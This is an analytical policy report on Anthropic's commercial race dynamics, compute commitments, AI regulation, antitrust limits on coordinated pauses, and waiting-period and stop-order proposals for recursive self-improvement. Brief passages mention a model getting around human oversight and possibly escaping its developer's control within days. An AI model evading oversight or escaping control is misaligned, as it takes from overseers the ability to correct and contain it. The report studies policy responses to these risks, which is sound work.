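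Huxiu reports that about 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from customers who pay by use. If a new model can do more of their work, they send it more, and Anthropic's revenue rises within weeks without a new contract. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. A large part of its growth has therefore come from customers finding more uses for Claude, although some may also have moved work from a rival.

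The revenue then buys computing power, which serves customers and trains the next model. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $7.3 billion in 2025 (160% of its revenue) and about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026 (48%). The share fell only because revenue grew so fast. If the extra chips lead to a better model, customers use more of it and the cycle repeats.

Anthropic has already committed to paying for many more rounds of this cycle. Huxiu counts more than $530 billion of computing commitments over the next eight to ten years, Mills gives $750 billion, and Mowshowitz gives about $800 billion. The totals probably differ because they include different contracts. Even the lowest averages $53 billion to $66 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so computing alone could take nearly all of it.

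Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can cut their use fairly quickly, but some of Anthropic's contracts require it to make minimum payments whatever the demand. Missing one payment could put it in default on other agreements. The company had about $131 billion in cash before the listing, enough for around two years of average payments. After that it needs much higher revenue or new investors, and it would struggle to get either with the second-best model.

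Rising prices for computing power slow the cycle. Renting computing power normally gets about 30% cheaper each year, but the price rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. When several developers spend their new revenue on the same scarce chips, each dollar buys less research. However, a company that drops out leaves the chips to its rivals.

### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how a shrinking lead affects revenue. Revenue grew 45% from the second quarter, to $16.8 billion, after growing about 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because the quality of Anthropic's models slipped for a time relative to OpenAI's and others'. He writes that users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

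He also mentions seasonal demand and problems with data retention. Growth of 144% a quarter could hardly have lasted anyway. Todd had predicted in the spring that a chip shortage would slow Anthropic down, and that its growth might fall towards OpenAI's once it could no longer take market share. But the sums are so large that even a small effect of model quality would matter. Another quarter of 144% growth would have brought in about $28 billion, $11 billion more than Anthropic got. If weaker models explain even a tenth of that difference, they cost Anthropic over $1 billion in three months.

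Anthropic was still growing 45% a quarter, or about 4.5-fold a year, which is faster than OpenAI was growing in the spring. OpenAI also kept growing three- or fourfold a year while Anthropic was overtaking it. In the two-firm race game, the faster company takes nearly the whole market when a lone racer wins 90% of the time, but that has not happened here so far. A fast-growing market leaves room for the company in second place, at least while customers keep finding new uses.

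The third quarter also suggests that customers don't always want the newest version. Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than 4.7 on benchmarks, but users disliked both. A business that has built software around one version has to retest it when the model changes, so it may prefer a stable model to one that improves every week. This weakens the case for continuous release much more than the case for continuous internal improvement, because the developer can keep building on its newest model and offer customers a new version only when the difference is large.

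Imitators shorten leads as well. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the strongest public models. Customers who can wait a few months don't have to pay a frontier developer much extra. Todd expects fierce competition from open models to keep prices below what AI is worth to its users. A lead is therefore most valuable for work that older models can't do at all.

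Companies disagree about how much of this catching up is copying. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger one's outputs, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

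The answer affects how a company would protect a lead. If distillation is the main cause, a developer could stay ahead for longer by selling only weaker models and keeping its best one private. If Chinese developers would have caught up mostly by themselves, secrecy would help much less. The contract terms probably don't help much in either case, because the developer has to notice that a customer is collecting outputs for training and then enforce the contract against a company that may be abroad. The terms do show what developers consider the most valuable use of a model, since Anthropic may use Claude to build the next Claude but doesn't want customers to use it to build a rival.

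A short lead makes winning any one round less valuable, but it also means that a company has to win again soon. The evidence so far suggests that the second effect is stronger. Customers can move their work within weeks, imitators follow within months, and payments for computing power continue for a decade, so a company that stops improving will soon have trouble making them. But all of this evidence comes from a period when people still led most AI research. If automated research starts to make leads grow, winning a single round could become much more valuable, and past sales would be a poor guide to its value.

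### Why Anthropic's shares rose when it slowed down

On November 30, Anthropic announced the 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and were up 12% later that day (Europa Press, 2026, *Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa*). If investors had thought that any delay would make Anthropic lose the market to OpenAI, the price should have fallen.

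We can't tell from one day's trading why the shares rose, though. They had been trading for less than two weeks and were very volatile. On the first day they fell about 13% between opening and closing. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm the rumours and some experts thought them overblown, but investors who believed them might have bought shares despite the delay.

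In the announcement, Anthropic also said it would use the time partly to protect its model's parameters from theft, which could lengthen its lead, and Amodei called for laws that would bind his competitors. Investors may have liked either of these, or concluded that a model needing so much preparation must be very powerful. The rise is at most modest evidence against the view that investors punish every delay, and it is almost no evidence of how they would react to a six-month pause while OpenAI carried on.

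### What researchers expect companies to do

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had left one. Nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. The interviewers found them through published papers, conference workshops, and personal contacts and recommendations, and promised them anonymity.

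Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 12 interviews, researchers suggested that a company with a model that could greatly speed up its research would keep it private to preserve its advantage, since selling it would also speed up competitors' research. In 10, they pointed out that chips serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. One researcher, who had left a frontier developer, guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do as much research as $1 million in salaries would pay for.

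That guess would make internal use look far better than selling. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned only about $2 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. But saving a salary brings in no cash, and Anthropic has contracts to honour. In ten interviews, researchers predicted the opposite for this kind of reason, saying that financial pressure would force companies to release their models. One startup founder said, "Holding a model back is expensive", and thought developers would need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Anthropic's listing alone raised four times that.

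Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve such models for internal use. But in their more detailed count, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected internal use, while a fifth expected public release and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments. Claude sorted the transcripts for this second count, and one person devised the categories for the other themes. Nobody checked whether someone else would have sorted the answers the same way, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight.

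The prediction of internal use has since proved partly correct. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview while the public could not, though the company gave security, not competition, as its reason.

Some researchers thought competitive pressure would make companies hide their best models, and others thought it would make companies sell them. Either way, companies would try to improve faster. One professor expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". But only three participants raised the conflict between commercial incentives and safety when they explained why automated research worried them. Many more worried that automated research would amplify every other risk or outrun people's ability to respond. These counts include only participants who brought up a subject, so they don't measure how many would have agreed if the interviewers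 had asked.

Staff at frontier developers know the companies best, but they also have the most reason to believe in the race. Field and colleagues found that researchers at these companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that firm believers choose to work at these companies, which have a reason to exaggerate to investors. Both accounts could be true. Field and colleagues sought a range of opinions and do not claim that their participants represent the field. Most of the participants do research and do not decide how fast a company moves.

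### The letter from AI company staff

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. If they had thought their employers could safely slow down alone, they could have asked them to. By asking a government for an international effort instead, they implied that companies need some assurance about their rivals before slowing down.

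Anthropic has taken a similar position. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said in June it favoured a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will take the other pacing steps only if the whole industry does.

The signatures show that worry about the speed of automated research extends well beyond a few prominent critics. The signatures don't show what the signatories would give up for a slower pace, or whether they would still want one if their own company were far ahead. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, or may only have feared for their jobs. Signing the letter is also consistent with working to speed up development of the next model, just as firms call for regulation while they race.

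Interviews and letters are better evidence of these beliefs about rivals than of the size of the prize. But as in the race game, such beliefs can be enough to keep a company racing.

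## Laws in force and what they do to continuous updating

A company that won't slow down on its own might do so if a law made its rivals slow down too. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States does this. Most of their rules apply when a company sells a product or changes one already on sale, and have little effect on the research that produces the next model. Competition law may also make it illegal for rivals to agree on a slower pace.

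| Law | Status in December 2026 | Updating a product on sale | Using a model for research inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for medical devices | In force | Free within an approved plan, otherwise usually a new application | No rule |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Free within a plan fixed in advance, otherwise often a new assessment | No rule |
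| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | No approval, but continuing duties to assess risk | Few duties until the model goes on sale |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 | No approval, but liability for harm | No rule |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No approval, but a public report with each substantial change | Risk assessments and reports to the state |
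| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, with stronger powers for the state |

### Changes to a product on sale

The most developed rules for software that updates itself are American rules for medical devices. A company that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device generally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A model that learned every day might therefore need permission every day. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI devices it had allowed until then typically used algorithms "locked" before sale.

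In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. A company submits the plan together with the device, and can later make the changes it describes without applying again. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company describes the changes, sets out in advance how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan can include changes that the software makes automatically. In a webinar transcribed in *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff suggested setting clear boundaries for automatic updates and limiting each plan to a small number of specific changes.

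One hypothetical example in the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance is hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it catches) stays within a set margin of the original's. The FDA left the numbers blank, so suppose the original catches 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 points.

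The maker retrains the model and tests it on 200 episodes. False alarms fall sharply, and the model catches 179 episodes, or 89.5%. That is above the limit of 87%, but with so few episodes the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94%, so the true figure could be below the limit. At the same success rate, the maker would need about 580 episodes to rule that out. If its hospitals supply 50 usable episodes a week, collecting them takes almost 12 weeks. The maker could reuse old test episodes for the next update, but in its guidance the regulator asks how makers will avoid learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly. In this example, the supply of test data limits the pace of updates more than the regulator does.

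Once the model passes, the maker can install it, tell users, update the label and record the change without applying to the FDA. If another round of retraining also enables the model to predict instability before it starts, the maker must apply again before selling the device for that use, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. This is true even if sensitivity and false alarms haven't changed and the new ability could save lives. Even a change listed in the plan falls outside it if the maker doesn't test the change as the plan specified.

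The maker must also compare each update with the original device, not the previous update. Otherwise, ten updates that each lost 2 percentage points could lower sensitivity from 90% to 70% without any of them breaking the limit.

This seems a good way to let a narrow product keep learning, but it would be hard to apply to a frontier model. The alarm does one thing, so its maker can list the likely improvements and write a test for each. Developers of frontier models often hope for abilities that nobody listed in advance. A plan covering everything such a model might learn would be either too long to test or too vague to limit anything. The FDA's rules also don't cover retraining inside the laboratory, so the maker could retrain its model every hour as long as it didn't sell the result.

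The EU AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, which include those that companies use in hiring and education. The provider must assess such a system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a later change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

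Software that ranks job applicants, for example, can retrain every week without a new assessment if the provider has documented how the ranking may change and what level of accuracy it must keep. If the provider starts selling the software for deciding whom to dismiss, that change of purpose requires a new assessment. For most systems of this kind, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so even an unplanned change requires testing and paperwork but not waiting for a regulator. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce feedback loops, such as when hiring software learns from its own earlier choices.

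None of this applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes these delays, of 16 and 12 months, to late technical standards and to national authorities not setting up their procedures in time. Systems already on sale when the rules start will mostly stay outside them until their design changes significantly, so a company can avoid the rules for longer by keeping its updates small.

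The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets companies update their products but makes them pay for harm. It expressly covers software and applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data without proving negligence. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.

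Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that updates every day has many chances to introduce a defect, but a company that leaves a known flaw in place is liable too. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to test updates more carefully, but only a weak reason to make fewer of them. It compensates people for harm from products on the European market, so it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory in California.

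### General-purpose models

Most frontier models are not high-risk systems under the AI Act, because they have no single purpose. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Amendments to the Act delayed the rules for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

A general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It doesn't need permission to train, sell or update the model. The rule on substantial modifications applies to high-risk systems and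 not to these models, so an update doesn't trigger a new approval. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a provider's updates after pretraining as part of the same model's life, so the duties continue but don't restart with each update.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office within the Commission now has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office could make a careless release very expensive, but mostly after the company had used the model to build the next one.

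### Models that a company uses only itself

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model goes on sale or into service. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of an AI system in the EU, which may cover internal coding agents. But such use doesn't trigger the duties for general-purpose models, which start when the company places the model on the EU market, and AI research isn't on the list of high-risk uses. If a developer runs its agents in San Francisco, its internal use doesn't count as putting them into service, because that use is outside the EU.

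European regulators might be able to apply the Act to some internal use of AI models. According to one of the Act's recitals, which guide how courts read it, a provider's own model can be exempt from these duties if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others. A regulator could argue that a model which writes most of the code for the next product is essential to it. Once a model is on sale, the provider must also assess systemic risks that come from its development. The voluntary code of practice for these duties lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. But the argument about the recital is untested, so it isn't a reliable way to slow a company down.

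Even the newest European ban does not restrict development. The 2026 amendments prohibit selling AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, but the European Union states in the recitals that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the underlying capabilities.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, regulates more of what happens inside a company. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later reinforcement learning and other material changes, so each update counts toward the threshold. A model that took $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, and another $4 \times 10^{24}$ for each update, would pass the threshold with its third update. A model that stays below the threshold isn't covered,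 however capable it is, so better algorithms could weaken this law just as they could weaken a fixed cap on computing power.

A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model "or use[s] it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies.

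SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a new or substantially changed model only when it makes the model available to others. A developer could finish training a model and start using it to develop the next one before sending the state another summary, so the state would learn about a risk after the company had already taken it. The law also lets the company decide what level of risk is too high.

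New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this ban. The governor objected that the June version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

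The remaining New York requirements are stronger than California's SB 53 in a few ways. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Developers need the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements without a new law, so New York could require earlier reports on internal use.

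The closest the RAISE Act comes to a licence is its rule that no large developer may develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contact people, but includes nothing about whether the model is safe. The company files it every two years or when the details change.

None of these laws prohibits a company from using a model to improve its successor. California and New York come closest to regulating this practice, because they require the company to assess the risks of doing it. But a company that reports a high risk can legally continue unless its own framework commits it to stop. It can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

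The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. In the two-firm race game, both companies paced themselves only when the expected fine reached about a third of the prize. The European maximum is much larger, at 3% of revenue. For Anthropic in 2026, that should come to well over $1 billion, which is still far less than a third of the prize.

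Violations are also hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, and the confidential summaries give the state some information, but a company's own summary is weak evidence of compliance.

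The state laws might not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law by order, so these laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. But a company deciding how much to invest in compliance may reasonably wonder how long the laws will apply.

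### Agreements between rivals to slow down

A company can legally slow down by itself at any time, but it runs into legal trouble if it seeks the same promise from its rivals. Anthropic has said it would join this kind of coordinated pause.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, so courts don't consider any justification for them. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a joint pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

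The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model fails, its developer stops work on it, the others pause work on similar models, and they all resume once the problem is fixed. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if the companies sign a contract with each other. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

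AI companies that agreed to a pause might not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the ban, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. He also quotes the Court's warning about output limits in a 1984 case on televised college football. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement between its teams, but the college sports association that had limited the broadcasts still lost. So a court could well accept that AI companies need some common rules and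 still strike down a pause.

Nobody has tested this in court, and the fear of a lawsuit may matter more than its likely result. Companies that lose can owe three times the damages they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. In the two-firm game, where the prize is 100, each company gains only 7.5 if both pace instead of race. If each expected an agreement to bring legal costs above 7.5, both would race even if they trusted each other completely.

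The existing exemptions fit a pause badly. In an earlier article, Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and limits damages, but excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law exempts the sharing of information about cyber threats, which might cover some safety research but not a promise to stop training. Federal agencies used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into replacing them. (The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from July, would exempt some work on AI security.)

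Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for urgent cooperation. That objection is fair for sharing news of a dangerous flaw, but less convincing for a pause that companies have been discussing since at least June, because they could already have a proposal under review. An unfavourable answer would be much better evidence of a legal barrier than their lawyers' fears.

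Rivals already cooperate where they have a common commercial interest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect Chinese competitors that distil their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This helps them protect their leads and weakens the claim that competition law prevents all useful cooperation, though sharing information about outsiders is much safer legally than agreeing to hold back a product. According to an article in ProMarket, AI companies risk breaking the Sherman Act even by sharing sensitive information for safety, if they do so without government oversight.

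Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control" technical development. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI companies could point out that the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, while a pause would hold back one that might endanger it. But the case shows that the Commission will punish an agreement about how far to develop a technology, even if the companies have not fixed prices.

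An agreement can still be legal under Article 101 if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves enough competition. Companies would have to argue that slower development produces better AI. They could also cite older cases in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted restrictions that served a legitimate public aim. In 2023, however, the court ruled that this argument can't be used for agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the object of a pause is to limit development or to prevent a disaster.

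Fines under Article 101 TFEU can reach 10% of worldwide revenue, more than three times the maximum for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A frontier developer could therefore face a larger European fine for agreeing with its rivals to slow down than for failing to assess its own model's risks.

A law that required all of them to slow down would remove most of this problem because, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a binding statute are not conspiring. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, asked for government help partly for this reason, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". An American statute would not bind the Commission or protect companies that agreed to do more than the statute required, so they would still need legal protection in Europe for any additional restraint.

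## Proposed restrictions and whether compliance could be checked

Several people and organisations want rules that would make every frontier developer slow down, but they disagree about what to limit. Some would restrict which models a company may use for research. Others would let a government stop a dangerous model, cap computing power, or pause the research altogether. Under any of these rules, someone outside the company would have to check whether it complies, which is much easier for some limits than for others.

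### A waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit most directly targets the self-improvement loop. Under the proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later make the period much longer. Reuters' *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that the wait would keep self-improvement from "accelerating out of control".

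A simple calculation gives an idea of how much time this would buy. Suppose the next generation needs 120 days of research at the speed of the old model, and the new model lets the company work $s$ times as fast. Without a wait, the research takes $120/s$ days. With a wait of $w$ days, staff carry on with the old model until the wait ends, then do the remaining work at the higher speed. The total is

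$$w+\frac{120-w}{s}=\frac{120}{s}+w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

so the wait adds $w(1-1/s)$ days.

| Research speed with the new model | Days with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 100 | 102 | 110 | 115 |
| 1.5 times | 80 | 85 | 100 | 110 |
| 3 times | 40 | 49 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 times | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

A wait always delays a generation by less than the length of the wait, because research continues in the meantime. The delay is longer when the new model is more useful. A 60-day wait makes a generation take 25% longer at $s = 1.5$ and twice as long at $s = 3$. The generation takes at least 60 days, however fast the new model is. This makes the wait useful as a speed limit, because it slows research only slightly while AI contributes little, but much more if self-improvement starts to accelerate out of control.

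Companies don't work in separate blocks of 120 days, though. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026. A developer that trains a new model every month or two will often have one that has just finished its wait, so its researchers would always work with a model about two months old. If research speed with the best model doubles every year, research with a 60-day-old model is about 11% slower than with the newest one. If it doubles every three months, the gap is 37%.

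Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, make the same point with a detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their runs, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delay can exceed the wait because several generations of AI each have to wait. In the simple formula, three generations at $s = 3$ would add 120 days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, though he describes these figures as highly uncertain medians. His estimates are similar to Gould and Bostock's, but both rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

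Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At $s = 3$, a 60-day wait per generation would take about nine generations to delay development by a year, so his critics are right that the initial period is too short for this purpose. His proposal leaves room to lengthen it, and Lifland supports the proposal provided it is only a first step. But a longer wait can at most cancel the speedup. In the example, a 120-day wait forces the company to build the whole next generation with the old model, which returns development to its earlier pace.

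A company could also try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, so that none is "significantly" better than the last. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes preventing this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. Suppose the rule applies to gains of 5 points or more on some index, and a company whose current model has completed its wait trains two more, each 4 points better than the one before. If the law compared each model only with its predecessor, neither would have to wait. Under the proposed rule, the second would have to wait because it is 8 points better than the last model that did. The American rules for medical software work in a similar way.

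### Barring the leader from its own best model

Jeremy Howard (2026), co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, proposed a simpler rule in June, under which the company with the top-ranked model may not use it for frontier research but everybody else may. He argued that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance."

This doesn't follow, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. If a generation again takes 120 days and the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the leader still needs 120 days because it has to work with its previous model. A rival with access to the leader's new model needs 80 days, plus the time to catch up with the leader's other knowledge. If catching up takes 20 days, the rival finishes after 100 days, which is the same delay as a 60-day wait would cause. If it takes more than 40 days, the leader finishes first, after 120.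 Howard's rule therefore slows the frontier least when companies are close together, which is also when they have the most reason to cut safety.

The rule would do more to weaken the incentive to race. A company that took the lead would give its rivals a better research tool than it could use itself, so automating research first would bring a much smaller advantage. Some companies might then prefer second place, or deliberately do badly on the tests that decide the ranking. Somebody would also have to rank unreleased models, and the leader would have to give rivals access to models with dangerous abilities, such as Mythos Preview. Howard would probably reply that it is more dangerous for one company to keep such a model to itself. He doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself. He offered the rule as what a leading company should accept if it says it wants to slow down.

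### Two bills for stopping a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, would let the government stop a particular model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it was referred to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Anthropic has been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October.

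| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence and must show that they are independent of the industry | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, by order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Later standards for evaluators | An agency sets and updates them | Only Congress can add them |
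| State laws on frontier safety | Mostly lose their force | Mostly lose their force, and states can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Both bills set a high bar for the risk, which must be imminent and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would require an evaluator that finds such a risk to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The company could demand an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

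A company that defies an order can be fined up to $10 million a day per violation. That is about 5% of what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter, so the fine for a single violation would be far smaller than the one needed to deter racing in the two-firm game. The bill also makes willful violations a crime, and executives would probably fear prosecution more than fines.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court before it could stop anything. The court would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of the research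 group LawAI objects that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This seems likely, because developers could choose and pay their own auditors, although the payment couldn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The draft requires judicial review before the government can order a company to stop a model, while the FRONTIER Act allows it afterwards. The best defence of the draft is that a government could abuse this power. An official might use a vague safety finding to punish a company that the administration dislikes, and a court would make that harder. But the Act also gives courts a role, and reviewing the order afterwards seems better when a model might escape its developer's control within days.

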